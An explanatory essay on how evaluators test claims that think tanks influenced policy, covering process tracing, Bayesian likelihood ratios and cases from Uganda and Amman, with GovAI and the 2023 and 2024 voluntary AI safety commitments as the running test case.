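# How to attribute policy influence to think tanks and research organisations, with the 2023 and 2024 AI commitments as the test case

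## What counts as influence on policy, and which AI commitments are at issue

Think tanks and research institutes often report that their work shaped a law, regulation or international agreement. These reports are usually influence claims, meaning statements that a named piece of research or advice helped produce a named feature of a policy. Social scientists have studied since the 1970s whether and how officials use research, and evaluators have developed methods for checking individual claims. Funders use these methods to learn what their grants achieved, and policy historians need them to say where a rule came from.

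In July 2023 and again in May 2024, leading AI companies signed voluntary safety commitments that governments had brokered. Researchers, including staff of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), had meanwhile been publishing ideas about how such companies should test and restrain their systems. Some of those ideas resemble provisions of the commitments, but resemblance alone does not show whether the research influenced them. A provision here means one identifiable undertaking within a policy text, such as a promise of outside testing before release.

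### Think tanks and their routes into policy

There is no agreed definition of a think tank. Stone and Ladi (2017), in *Policy Analysis & Think Tanks In Comparative Perspective*, define it broadly as a body that engages in research, analysis and communication for policy development, in the public or the private domain. In the Anglo-American tradition such bodies are non-governmental organisations, but German political parties have their own research foundations, some Chinese think tanks sit inside government, and Japan's Mitsubishi Research Institute makes a profit. The broad definition is useful for AI because much of the relevant work comes from research centres that rarely call themselves think tanks. Most think tanks are small. An early survey found that the typical one had about a dozen researchers and an annual budget of roughly $2 million to $3.5 million, and Stone and Ladi thought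 little had changed since.

Think tanks try to influence policy most visibly by publishing reports, journal articles and newspaper commentary. They also advise in private, at workshops and off-the-record meetings, and a few build a standing relationship with one ministry, as the Overseas Development Institute in London did with the UK's Department for International Development. Their staff testify at hearings, sit on official committees and train civil servants. Some staff take government jobs and some officials move to think tanks, an exchange known as the revolving door. Stone and Ladi argue that think tanks' long-term influence on government comes more through people than through papers.

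Private conversations are harder to assess than reports because they usually leave no date or text that anyone can compare with the policy. Analysts who change employer also bring ideas with them without citing the sources. Informal access to officials varies by country too. According to a summary of a guest lecture in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Evaluation's Impact*, Carol Weiss, the Harvard scholar whose work dominates this subject, said that researchers often have access to officials in the UK, but that such access is rare and limited in the United States. The first set of AI commitments came from Washington and the second from London and Seoul, so the same research body may have had quite different chances of influencing each.

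Expectations of think tanks' influence should start low. According to Stone and Ladi, relatively few think tanks make key contributions to decisions, and governments sometimes use them to lend intellectual respectability to a policy already chosen.

### Instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use

A claim that research influenced a policy has to specify how officials used the research. Writers usually distinguish instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use. *The Historical Development of Evaluation Use* (Alkin and King, 2016) traces the first two terms to Robert Rich and the third to Karin Knorr, all in work from 1977, although the distinction is commonly credited to Weiss. Weiss contributed the idea of "enlightenment", which is another name for conceptual use. Her 1979 list, summarised in AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, has seven models. The threefold version has survived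 because it is easier to apply.

In instrumental use, officials apply a finding directly to a decision. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) gives the clearest example, the United States census, which determines almost by formula how many seats each state has in the House of Representatives. The Council calls such cases uncommon, and Weiss explained why. Someone must face a well-defined decision and have the authority to make it. The decision must depend at least partly on information, and clear findings must arrive before it is made, without offending strong political interests. She thought it "wildly optimistic" to expect these conditions to coincide often.

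Conceptual use changes how officials think about a problem, without any single decision following from a single study. Weiss's research on D.A.R.E., an American programme in which police officers taught schoolchildren to refuse drugs, provides an example. Randomised evaluations found that pupils who took the course were no less likely to use drugs as teenagers, but school districts kept the programme anyway. People in many districts told Weiss's team that they valued the contact between children and police, or that their own experience was good. About eight years after the first negative results, many districts in the study were cutting back the programme or dropping it. Weiss interpreted this as enlightenment, but she also noted that teenage drug abuse no longer looked like the crisis it had been in the early 1980s, which might have weakened support for the programme even without any research.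 The role of the evidence therefore remains uncertain, even with randomised trials and interviews in sixteen districts.

Policy-makers use research symbolically when they use it to justify a position or to look competent. *Research impact on policy-making is often understood in instrumentalist terms* (Boswell, 2014) gives the example of immigration policy in the UK, Germany and the European Commission. Policy-makers there used much of the research, and probably most of it, either to support claims they already wanted to make or to signal that their decisions had a sound basis. They could send that signal by commissioning a study or hosting a research unit, whatever the research concluded.

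The same document can have instrumental, conceptual and symbolic uses. The social scientist Donald Pelz, quoted by Alkin and King, imagined an official choosing between two options. If evidence tips the choice, its use is instrumental. If the official has already chosen and the evidence strengthens the belief, the use is conceptual. If the official then shows the same evidence to a legislative committee, the use is symbolic. The type of influence therefore depends on the order of events, and an assessor who doesn't know when the decision was made cannot classify it. *New Evidence on Instrumental, Conceptual, and Symbolic Utilization of University Research* (Amara, Ouimet and Landry, 2004) reports a survey of 833 government officials, which found that all three types of use played a significant role at the same time.

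Conceptual use is the hardest of the three to trace, partly because of how policy gets made. In *Evaluation for Decisions*, a 1987 address to American evaluators, Weiss described decisions that nobody consciously takes. Small steps in many offices close off options until a line of action exists, and the people involved act throughout on what they already know. By then an idea from research may have passed through aides, journalists, interest groups and commissions, and the official who acts on it may never have heard of the study. Asking the official helps little if the change was too gradual to notice. The William T. Grant Foundation, which funds research on how schools and agencies use evidence, suggests looking for interviews or documents that attribute an idea to particular researchers, since that makes it less likely that the idea was merely "in the air".

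Instrumental use can also be hard to see. Boswell argues that governments advertise research when its value is symbolic and have little reason to mention it when it changed a policy. If so, a prominent citation is weaker evidence of influence than it looks, and the lack of one is weaker evidence against influence. Her claim is an expectation about incentives, drawn from a field where symbolic politics is common, and she concedes that technical policy areas may differ. AI safety testing is technical, but a summit announcement is also symbolic, so her argument probably applies at least partly to the commitments.

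### Agenda, content, wording and timing

Claims of influence also differ over what the research changed. *The challenges and approaches of measuring research impact and influence* (Siar, 2023) describes an Overseas Development Institute scheme with five kinds of policy impact: changes in attitudes, behaviour, procedure and policy content, and public commitments from government. A different division works better for a short negotiated text.

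Influence on the agenda brings a subject up for decision, and influence on content changes what a provision requires. Influence on wording changes how the text phrases that requirement, and influence on timing changes when the parties adopt it or when it falls due. In the 2024 commitments, for example, companies promise to set thresholds for intolerable risk. One research body might have spent years persuading officials that severe risks from advanced AI deserved a summit, while company lawyers wrote every sentence of the result. Another might have supplied the word "intolerable" for a promise that the companies had already accepted. A third might have had its proposal adopted a year earlier than anyone expected because a draft was ready when officials needed one. All three could say that they influenced the provision, but the first would mean the agenda, the second the wording and the third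 the timing.

Each kind of influence needs its own evidence. Shared phrasing is mainly evidence of influence on wording, while early speeches and meeting programmes are almost entirely evidence of influence on the agenda. A claim that doesn't specify the kind of influence is almost impossible to refute, because the person making it can switch to another kind when challenged. Research can also weaken a provision or keep it out of a text, which the finished document doesn't show.

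### Attribution, contribution and the attribution problem

Attribution means estimating how much of an outcome is due to one actor, whereas contribution means only that the actor was one of its causes. Funders would often like attribution. On Think Tanks, a website for people who run and study such organisations, asks whether anyone can assign 10%, 20% or 75% of a policy change to a single actor, and doubts that the exercise is worth much.

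Dividing credit for a policy into percentages is difficult partly because percentages make sense when each cause contributes a separate part of the outcome, which seldom happens in policy-making. Suppose a provision appeared only because a research body proposed it and a government official championed it, and it would have failed without either. If we measure each one's share by what would have been lost without it, each gets 100%, and the shares add up to 200%. Now suppose two institutes independently proposed the same provision and either proposal would have been enough. Removing one changes nothing, so by the same test each institute gets zero, even though the idea clearly came from research.

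A contribution claim avoids having to divide up credit, but it can become trivial because dozens of people contribute something to any policy. To be worth testing, the claim must be that without this research the provision would have been absent, weaker, later or worded differently. Such a claim depends on the counterfactual, which is what the policy would have been if the research had not existed.

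The core of what evaluators call the attribution problem is that nobody can observe what would have happened without the work being evaluated. The D.A.R.E. researchers could compare pupils who took the course with pupils who did not, but nobody can compare 2023 with a version of that year in which GovAI published nothing. Siar notes that experimental methods can establish attribution but do not suit studies of policy influence, because an acceptable comparison is so hard to find.

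Attribution is also difficult because many actors push in the same direction at once, and policies tend to draw on a body of research more than on one study, so crediting a single paper will often be a mistake. Siar cites an estimate that research findings take 17 years on average to reach policy and practice, but the AI commitments do not fit that figure well. *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), from the American privacy organisation EPIC, places the first set only six months after the US standards agency NIST issued its voluntary framework for managing AI risk. Either the research influenced policy unusually fast, or the ideas were older than the papers that now seem to match the text. A short interval leaves fewer documents to examine, but it also means that many people were writing similar things at the same time.

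### GovAI and the two sets of commitments

GovAI is a non-profit research organisation, founded at the University of Oxford, that studies how governments and companies should manage advanced AI. It publishes research, advises policy-makers and trains people who go on to work in the field, so it could influence policy by most of the routes described above. The UK government's announcement of the 2024 commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), quotes GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel. He called the commitments "a crucial and historic step forward" and expected them to speed up shared standards. The quotation shows that the government wanted GovAI's endorsement. It is poor evidence that GovAI shaped the text, since more than twenty other outside figures gave supportive statements, and governments collect such statements for the legitimising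 purpose that Boswell describes.

The White House announced the first set of commitments on 21 July 2023. Seven companies signed: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), by the law firm Jones Day, counts eight undertakings and calls them non-binding. They included testing security, reporting vulnerabilities and marking AI-generated images. *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I. safety rules* (2023), by the Associated Press, reported that the administration meant the pledge as an immediate measure while it sought legislation from Congress, and that the text did not specify who would audit the companies.

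The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed on 21 May 2024, the first day of a summit in Seoul co-hosted by the UK and South Korea. All seven earlier signatories joined, along with Cohere, G42, IBM, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. These commitments are also voluntary but more demanding. Eight numbered undertakings, grouped under three outcomes, cover how companies assess severe risks, who inside the company is accountable and what outsiders get to see. Each company was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. A separate paragraph reaffirms existing practices, several of which the White House pledge had already covered, and the UK government acknowledged that the new text built on the American one. A claim to have influenced that paragraph is therefore a claim about events in 2023 or earlier.

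The same announcement suggests how many parties could claim a share of the credit. OpenAI's representative pointed to the company's Preparedness Framework, adopted the year before. Amazon's representative called the commitments the culmination of a multi-year effort, and Microsoft's president dated his company's work on responsible AI to 2016. These companies also have an interest in claiming credit, so their statements deserve the same scrutiny as a think tank's.

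For a statute, an assessor could begin to sort out such claims from the public record, because a bill is normally published in successive versions, amendments have sponsors, and committees print the evidence they hear. A negotiated pledge is published only in its finished form. The UK government's official page for *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has a change log with two entries: the first publication, and a February 2025 update that added more organisations. The AGORA database files its copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) as "proposed" and not yet enacted, a category that fits bills but makes little sense for a promise that companies had already made. In the text, the companies promise to take account of emerging best practice and science, but it lists no sources.

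It is just as unclear how the White House pledge was made. According to the Associated Press, technology executives visited the White House in May 2023, and officials consulted other countries about the commitments. Neither fact shows who proposed which undertaking, or what a company struck out before it signed. On Think Tanks observes that a lobbyist can point to a specific article in an amended law, but neither of these pledges has published drafts that would show such a change.

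## Stating the claim and testing it: process tracing

Process tracing tests a causal claim about a single case by looking for the traces that each step of the process should have left. It appeals to people who study policy mainly because it needs no comparison group. *Clearing the fog* (Befani, D'Errico and colleagues, 2016) advised evaluators of policy work to stop estimating a net effect and ask instead whether a clearly defined process of change had taken place. That question is easier to answer but narrower, because a process can take place and still make little difference to the outcome.

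### Narrowing the claim

A claim that specifies the kind of influence, such as that GovAI influenced the wording of the AI commitments, is still too vague to test. Barbara Befani, an evaluation methodologist at the University of Surrey, recommends a much longer statement. Her *Diagnostic evaluation and Bayesian Updating* (2020) proposes a claim that an institution used a named document in a specified way to produce a second document, and that the second document informed a process that led to a particular section of the institution's policy. Each part of this claim can be false on its own, and each should have left different traces.

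Evaluators rarely arrive at such a sentence on the first attempt. *Credible Explanations of Development Outcomes* (Befani, 2021) describes a case from Amman, where a toolkit for analysing cities in crisis had supposedly influenced the municipality. The toolkit came from the International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED), a British research institute. After interviews, the evaluators narrowed the claim to the city's resilience strategy. They then found that IIED had published the toolkit a month after the strategy appeared. On further questioning, they learned that an aid organisation had used templates from a draft of the toolkit to design interviews for a study, and that the study's recommendations had gone into the strategy.

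A publication date therefore refutes only a claim about the published version. This matters in AI governance because researchers often circulate drafts for months. But the Amman evaluators also changed their claim when a fact contradicted it, which ought to make a reader nervous. The change was legitimate because the new claim had implications they had not yet checked. They obtained the interview protocols and compared them with the draft toolkit, and the comparison could have contradicted the new claim.

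Befani advises testing whatever claim one can convincingly demonstrate, even if it is smaller than one had hoped. A funder may later mistake a strong result about interview templates for one about the city's strategy.

### Writing down the rivals

A rival explanation is another account of how the provision came about. The obvious rival to Befani's model claim is that a different organisation's document had the same influence. She recommends formally testing at least a handful of rival explanations. Evaluators who skip this step tend to trace every contact between the institution and their own client but neglect the institution's contacts with other think tanks.

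Some rival explanations exclude the influence claim, and others can be true alongside it. In *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011), the standard short introduction to the method, Collier assumed that rivals exclude each other. In a 2019 addendum, Collier recommended Sherry Zaks's broader scheme, which distinguishes mutually exclusive rivals from coincident, congruent and inclusive ones. Mutually exclusive rivals are probably uncommon in policy-making. Suppose a company's own safety framework was one source of a provision in the 2024 commitments. This would rule out the claim that the provision came only from GovAI's research, but not the claim that the research contributed. The company might even have drawn on the research when it wrote its framework.

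An apparent rival explanation can turn out to be part of the claim being tested. In Malawi, evaluators examined whether an advocacy centre had shaped the national environmental policy. Government consultants had written the drafts, the UN Development Programme had produced its own policy review, and a public consultation had allegedly supplied some of the content. The evaluators established that the consultation was not a separate source, because the centre had helped to organise it.

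### The four tests

Process tracers sort evidence by how finding it, or failing to find it, would affect the claim. Collier, adapting earlier work by Andrew Bennett and Stephen Van Evera, distinguishes four tests by whether passing is necessary, sufficient, both or neither for accepting the claim. The last column of the table adds two probabilities that Befani uses to describe the same tests. Sensitivity is the probability of seeing the evidence if the influence claim is true, and Type I error is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

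| Test | Passing | Failing | What passing does to exclusive rivals | Sensitivity and Type I error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Keeps the claim relevant, without confirming it | Weakens it slightly | Weakens them slightly | Neither is decisive |
| Hoop | Keeps the claim relevant, without confirming it | Eliminates it | Weakens them somewhat | High sensitivity |
| Smoking gun | Confirms the claim | Weakens it somewhat | Weakens them substantially | Low Type I error |
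| Doubly decisive | Confirms the claim | Eliminates it | Eliminates them | High sensitivity, low Type I error |

A meeting between a researcher and an official is a straw in the wind, since such meetings are common and mostly lead to nothing. A hoop test is whether the research, at least in draft, reached someone who could affect the text before the parties settled it. Failing this test rules the claim out, but plenty of research passes it and changes nothing. An email in which an official pastes a paragraph from the research into the draft policy is a smoking gun. Most officials who borrow an idea never send such an email, so its absence is only weak evidence against the claim. Doubly decisive evidence is rare and usually concerns a less interesting part of the claim, such as whether the research existed at all.

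Collier warns against treating the categories rigidly, and the same evidence can change category depending on which records the assessor can see. If a complete set of drafts shows no trace of a research paper, the claim that the paper influenced the wording fails a hoop test. The public record of the AI commitments contains no drafts, so finding no trace of a paper there is almost no evidence against that claim.

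### Bayes' rule in odds form

The four labels cannot show what several findings amount to together, particularly when they conflict. Bayes' rule can, if the assessor is willing to state the two probabilities as numbers. The simplest version uses odds, meaning the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.5 is odds of 1, and 0.75 is odds of 3. The rule is then a multiplication:

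odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × (sensitivity ÷ Type I error)

The quotient in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If evidence is four times as probable when the claim is true as when it is false, it multiplies the odds by four, whatever they were before. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged, however impressive it looks. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

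If the assessor looked properly for a piece of evidence and didn't find it, its absence is also evidence, and the multiplier is (1 − sensitivity) ÷ (1 − Type I error).

Befani applies this to an invented but typical case, in which a think tank says that its document shaped an institution's strategy. The prior, or the probability that the claim is true before any evidence is considered, is 0.5. She considers three findings: the two documents broadly agree in content, they share a fairly large amount of identical text, and the think tank gave the institution confidential drafts in advance. The last two columns of the table show the probability after each finding alone, and after that finding is combined with those above it.

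| Finding | Sensitivity | Type I error | Multiplier if found | Multiplier if not found | Belief after this finding alone | Running belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad agreement of content | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.9 | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Matching text | 0.50 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Drafts shared in advance | 0.70 | 0.15 | 4.7 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.99 |

Broad agreement is a hoop test. An institution that had used the document would almost certainly agree with it, but so would many institutions that had never seen it, because positions spread through a field. Finding agreement therefore raises the odds only from 1 to 1.9. Finding matching text multiplies them by ten, to 19, which is a probability of 0.95. The shared drafts raise the odds to about 89, a probability of 0.989 (Befani gives 0.988).

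Now suppose the documents agree in content but share no identical text. Assessors of short policy texts usually find this, and think tanks regularly present it as a success. The agreement multiplies the odds by 1.9 and the lack of identical text multiplies them by 0.526. The product is 1, so the two findings together leave the probability at 0.5.

The multiplication assumes that the two findings are independent, which they aren't, but dropping that assumption doesn't change the result. Suppose identical text never occurs without agreement. The chance of agreement without identical text is then 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45 if the claim is true and 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45 if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is still 1.

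Befani also offers a verbal scheme for assessors who don't want to use numbers. In it, she describes a passed hoop test with no smoking gun as "possible support" for the claim, and she gives this very combination as an example. But by her own figures, the combination doesn't support the claim at all. The verbal scheme doesn't account for the weight of the missing smoking gun, which should be quite large with a sensitivity of 0.50.

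Calculating the probability can also settle cases where the two tests seem to cancel out. If the text matches but the content broadly disagrees, the claim passes the smoking gun test and fails the hoop test, and Befani's figures again leave the probability at the prior of 0.5. She then changes the figures modestly, giving the smoking gun test a sensitivity of 0.30 and a Type I error of 0.10, and the hoop test 0.97 and 0.40. Both tests keep their labels, but the same pair of results now lowers the probability to 0.13.

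All these results depend on how many other organisations are making the same proposals. When many are, as with AI safety in 2023, the Type I error for broad agreement should be much higher than 0.50. If it is 0.90, finding broad agreement but no matching text lowers belief in the claim from 0.5 to about 0.36.

The result also depends on the prior. Befani uses 0.5 so that the conclusion rests on the evidence, but this isn't neutral if, as Stone and Ladi hold, relatively few think tanks make key contributions to decisions. With a prior of 0.1, the full set of three findings gives a posterior of 0.91 instead of 0.99. The likelihood ratio doesn't depend on the prior, so if an assessor reports it, readers can apply their own prior.

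### The gorilla permits in Uganda

The best-documented use of this method on a real influence claim concerns tourism in Uganda. Visitors to the mountain gorillas of Bwindi Impenetrable National Park buy a permit, and the communities around the park receive part of the money. In October 2014 the board of the Uganda Wildlife Authority decided to raise the communities' share from 5 to 10 dollars per permit. (The summary of IIED's *Influencing policy change in Uganda* describes this as an increase in the permit fee itself.) The Uganda Poverty and Conservation Learning Group, a network that IIED led, believed it had helped bring about the decision.

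The evaluators started from the claim that the network had influenced conservation decisions in Uganda. They narrowed it to the Wildlife Authority, then to the 5-dollar increase, and finally to the following sequence of events. The network and its partners studied why people kept using the park's resources illegally, and found that people thought the benefits of conservation were unfairly shared. The network's chairman then wrote to the Authority asking it to raise the share from 5 to 10 dollars, and someone who belonged to both the network and the Authority championed the change.

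Befani's 2021 guide calculates a probability for each part of the claim. It is practically certain (0.9998) that the research took place, since the report exists and people discussed its contents. She uses four findings to assess the statement that the network contributed to the decision by influencing its content and perhaps its timing.

| Finding | Sensitivity | Type I error | Likelihood ratio |
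|---|---|---|---|
| Emails or minutes acknowledge the research | 0.77 | 0.28 | 2.75 |
| The network's letter requests the exact change | 0.50 | 0.15 | 3.3 |
| No other report with similar conclusions turned up | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| A network member proposes the change in board minutes | 0.60 | 0.05 | 12 |

The ratios multiply to 165, which raises a prior of 0.5 to 0.994. The same procedure gives a probability of about 0.01 for the rival claim that the Authority relied on somebody else's research.

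The weak point in the 0.994 figure is the Type I error for the letter and the minutes. A campaigning network that senses a decision coming has good reason to ask for it, and its member on the inside has good reason to propose it. Both documents are therefore strong evidence that the network pressed for the change, but weaker evidence that the pressure worked. Type I errors of 0.40 and 0.30, which seem defensible, would lower the result to 0.91. Befani's own judgement also changes within the guide, where she first describes the acknowledgements in emails and minutes as having low sensitivity and later gives them a sensitivity of 0.77.

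She was more cautious when the evaluation came out. In an interview in IIED's *Taking a more rigorous approach to evaluation* (2017), she said that confidence in some components had not been very high because the team could not talk to people who might have given stronger evidence, and that this affected confidence in the overall claim. The interview also includes causes missing from the four findings. The gorilla fee had just risen, so communities were pushing especially hard for a bigger share, and the Authority was worried about illegal activity in the park.

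None of this rules out the network's claim, but it matters for judging how much difference the network made. One rival explanation in the guide is that the Authority was already considering a similar decision but hadn't worked out the details or realised how urgent it was. On Befani's figures, written evidence of this would raise the probability of that explanation from 0.5 to 0.83. If it were true, the network would have influenced the timing and perhaps the amount, but the Authority would already have had the idea. In IIED's summary of the evaluation, the network appeared to have "accelerated and shaped" the decision, which is compatible with this explanation.

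The result also calls for caution because an internal IIED team evaluated a network that IIED led. The network had put the case forward as an example of good practice, so 0.994 can't be taken as typical of such networks.

Befani and Stedman-Bryce (2017) introduced Contribution Tracing in *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation*, using an evaluation of Oxfam's work on the Universal Health Care campaign in Ghana. The method combines the tests described above with explicit criteria for collecting data and measuring confidence. In the acknowledgements to the 2021 guide, Befani credits Oxfam with pioneering process tracing in development evaluation and describes her own part as reworking an existing application into a Bayesian one. Reworking is a good way to develop a method, but anyone who assigns probabilities to a finished evaluation already knows what evidence was found.

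### A chain of steps

Claims about policy usually have several steps, and confidence in one step doesn't justify confidence in the next. The Amman evaluators were practically certain that the draft toolkit had shaped the interview protocols, because 11 of the 15 protocols contained extensive matching text. They were just as sure that the city's strategy had adopted the recommendations, because about 650 words were nearly identical.

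The evidence for the link between the two was weaker. The evaluators had no matching text to show that the research behind the recommendations had used the protocols. They had only a file-system record that somebody had last opened the protocols shortly before the fieldwork began. They gave this evidence a sensitivity of 0.75 and a Type I error of 0.20, which raised the probability of the link from 0.5 to 0.79.

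The claim that the toolkit influenced the strategy requires every link to hold, so its probability cannot exceed 0.79. For a different kind of causal claim, Befani's guide likewise advises that confidence in the whole should not exceed confidence in its weakest part. Reports often put their best-evidenced step in the headline instead. For a research body, that is usually the first step, publishing the idea, and the weakest is the use of the idea by someone with power over the text.

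### Invented probabilities

The most common objection is that the numbers are made up. Nobody has records of enough similar policy processes to count how often two unconnected organisations produce matching text. Doctors can count how often a test is wrong because they eventually learn which patients had the disease, but evaluators rarely learn whether an organisation actually influenced a policy.

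Befani accepts that most of the probabilities are subjective but argues that stating them lets others challenge them. A critic who thinks matching text is more common than the evaluator assumed can offer examples and recalculate. The usual alternative is to call the evidence "strong" without explaining what that means. Befani also recommends using established procedures to obtain estimates from several experts. These procedures differ mainly in how much discussion they allow before the experts answer.

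Assessors can use ranges if single numbers seem too precise. Befani's scale translates "highly confident" into 0.85 to 0.95 and "reasonably certain" into 0.95 to 0.99. For the matching text in her example, she keeps the sensitivity at 0.50. If she is highly confident that such text would not appear without influence, the Type I error is between 0.05 and 0.15 and the resulting belief is between 0.77 and 0.91. If she is reasonably certain, the belief is between 0.91 and 0.98. Two sensible people could easily disagree by one step on this verbal scale, and that step moves the result from cautious confidence to near certainty.

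Another of her arguments for doing the arithmetic is that people are bad at it in their heads. In an experiment she cites, people drew twelve balls from one of two bags, replacing each ball before the next draw. One bag held 700 red balls and 300 blue, and the other held the reverse. Participants who drew eight red and four blue put the probability that they had the mostly red bag at 0.7 on average. The correct answer is 0.97, because each of the four surplus red balls multiplies the odds by 7/3.

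The experiment is a good argument for using the formula when the likelihoods are known. It is less persuasive here, because the likelihoods are unknown and the person choosing them often works for the organisation making the claim. That person is more likely to overrate the evidence than to underrate it. Befani suggests distrusting a low Type I error or a low sensitivity when the evaluator or the client wants the claim to be true. A low Type I error makes favourable evidence look stronger, and a low sensitivity makes missing evidence easier to excuse. The selection of evidence also affects the Type I error, but that is a separate problem.

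A defensible use of the method reports the likelihood ratios, shows how the result changes when the disputed ratios change, and does not treat the final decimal places as meaningful.

### Evidence that is not independent

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if the findings are independent of one another, both when the claim is true and when it is false. Ignoring this condition can greatly inflate confidence in the claim. A single statement with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a Type I error of 0.40 raises a probability of 0.5 to only 0.6. If treated as independent, six such statements raise it to 0.92 and ten to more than 0.98. But if all ten come from colleagues who agreed on their story at a staff meeting, the probability should still be 0.6.

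Sources can also be independent if a claim is true but not if it is false. Befani imagines employees who want an evaluator to believe in a success that never happened. They have more reason to coordinate their answers than employees describing a real success, so their agreement is least informative when the claim is false, which is when the evaluator most needs reliable evidence.

She acknowledges this flaw in her own worked example, where an institution that received the drafts is more likely to agree with the document. If matching text never occurs without agreement, agreement also adds nothing once an assessor has found matching text. Leaving agreement out lowers the final probability from 0.989 to 0.979, and the drop is small only because the other evidence is so strong.

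The assessor can treat dependent findings as one piece of evidence and estimate a single pair of probabilities for all of them, or discount the later ones. Befani discounts by moving the sensitivity and the Type I error towards each other until the gap between them halves. In the Uganda case, the letter and the board minutes both bear on whether the network used its findings to make the request. The letter alone gives a probability of 0.980. Adding the minutes raises it to 0.9997 if the two documents are treated as independent, or to 0.993 after one round of discounting. The amount of discounting is arbitrary, but the comparison shows that most of the certainty comes from the letter.

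The mathematically complete solution is to estimate each finding's probability given all the findings before it. Tasha Fairfield and Andrew Charman, who have done most to develop formal Bayesian process tracing in political science, recommend this. Befani finds it mostly impractical in evaluations, mainly because people's estimates depend on the order in which they consider the evidence.

Both orders should give the same answer. In another of her cases, Brazilian slaughterhouses signed an agreement not to buy cattle from deforesters and then invested in complying with it. She puts the probability of signing at 0.95 and of investing, given signing, at 0.80, so the probability of both together is 0.76. In the other order, she puts the probability of investing at 0.77 and of signing, given investing, at 0.99, which also gives 0.76. If the two answers differ, there is a mistake in the estimates,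 so trying both orders is a useful check even for an assessor who then chooses a simpler method.

### The dispute over Bayesian process tracing

Zaks published a broader critique, *Updating Bayesian(s)*, in 2021. Advocates had promised that Bayesian process tracing would deal fully with rival explanations and protect researchers against confirmation bias as they moved between hypotheses and evidence. Zaks argued that, in its current state, it introduced more bias than it removed. Bennett, Charman and Fairfield replied in *Understanding Bayesianism* (2022) that she had misunderstood the method.

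Part of the dispute concerns rival explanations that can both be true. Fairfield and Charman compare hypotheses that exclude each other, which seems to fit policy-making badly. They answer that compatible rivals can always be restated as exclusive ones. For a given provision, these might be that only the research body contributed, only a company did, both did, or neither did. This is logically sound, but each additional rival doubles the list, so five possible contributors make 32 combinations.

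Befani avoids the problem by comparing each claim with its own negation, so that several claims can be true at once. This is simpler, but the negation covers very different situations. Without any influence from the research body, the chance of closely matching text might be 0.01 if the drafters worked alone, but 0.50 if they and the research body both borrowed from an earlier standard. An assessor who gives the common source a one in five chance in the no-influence case should use a Type I error of about 0.11. With a sensitivity of 0.50, the likelihood ratio is then less than 5, whereas ignoring the common source would make it 50. Under either approach, an assessor needs to list the rival explanations before estimating the probabilities.

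The other main disagreement is about hindsight. Researchers normally revise their hypotheses as they learn more, as the evaluators did in Amman. Fairfield and Charman hold that evidence supports a hypothesis equally well whichever came first, and that a hypothesis contrived to fit the facts should get a low prior. This logic seems right to most people who accept Bayesian reasoning. But the person who contrived the hypothesis also has to assign the low prior, and there is no such penalty if every claim starts at 0.5, as in Befani's influence cases.

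As a cruder safeguard, practitioners can fix the probabilities before collecting the evidence. *Bayesian Confidence Updating*, by the British evaluation firm Itad, describes how the firm did this in 2021 and 2022, when it studied whether British International Investment, the UK government's development finance institution, had drawn private investors into its projects. Itad's team began with too many hypotheses, testing separately whether the institution had been "influential" in another investor's decision and whether it had been "critical", meaning that the investor would otherwise have stayed out. When one source called the institution influential and another called it critical, the team counted each statement against the other hypothesis, and both hypotheses ended at a probability of 0.27.

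The team concluded that it should have tested only for influence, and with both statements counted as support, that hypothesis reached 0.76. The correction was right, but the original error was logical. Anyone critical to a decision also influenced it, so testimony for the stronger claim can never count against the weaker one. Assessors of the AI commitments could make the same error, because "GovAI's work contributed to this provision" is a weaker version of "the provision would not exist without GovAI".

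Itad also found that its rival explanations were less exclusive than it had assumed. Some took the form "another financier influenced the investor, and British International Investment did not". Interviews often supported the first half but not the second, so the team removed the second half and tested it separately.

Its last piece of advice is to check whether the final figure agrees with what the team understood from its interviews and documents. This check caught a mistake, but it also weakens the protection gained by setting the probabilities in advance. A team that re-examines only surprising results will miss errors that produce the results it expected. Publishing the original figure next to the revised one, with the reason for the change, would help readers judge whether the team corrected a mistake or adjusted the figure to match its expectations.

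## Finding what else could have produced the policy: the multiple streams framework

Process tracing depends on a good list of rival explanations but offers little help in drawing one up. Assessors who work closely with a research body tend to think first of other institutes with similar papers and can easily overlook elections, public alarm and the companies' own plans. The multiple streams framework covers all of these. The American political scientist John Kingdon introduced it in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) to explain why governments take up some subjects and ignore others. It is useful for dating events and finding rival explanations, but poor at showing which of them caused a provision.

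### Problems, proposals and politics

Kingdon based the framework on about 240 interviews about American federal policy, mostly health and transport. He adapted it from a 1972 model of universities as "garbage cans", in which problems and solutions pile up with little connection until someone has to make a choice. In his version, three streams of activity run largely independently.

The problem stream consists of conditions that policy-makers think they should do something about. Most conditions never become problems in this sense. *From policy theory to application* (Herweg, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis) describes three ways a condition can become one: an indicator such as unemployment gets worse, a crisis or other striking event occurs, or feedback shows that an existing programme isn't working.

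The policy stream consists of proposals and the specialists who develop them, including civil servants, academics, legislative staff and interest groups. Kingdon compared it to the primeval soup in which life began. In passages excerpted in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making*, he describes specialists trying out ideas over lunch, circulating papers, and revising proposals after objections. He called this process "softening up" and thought it often took years. He also thought that change came more from recombining old ideas than from new ones. The proposals that survive are technically feasible, fit the specialists' values, have tolerable costs and have some chance of being accepted by decision-makers.

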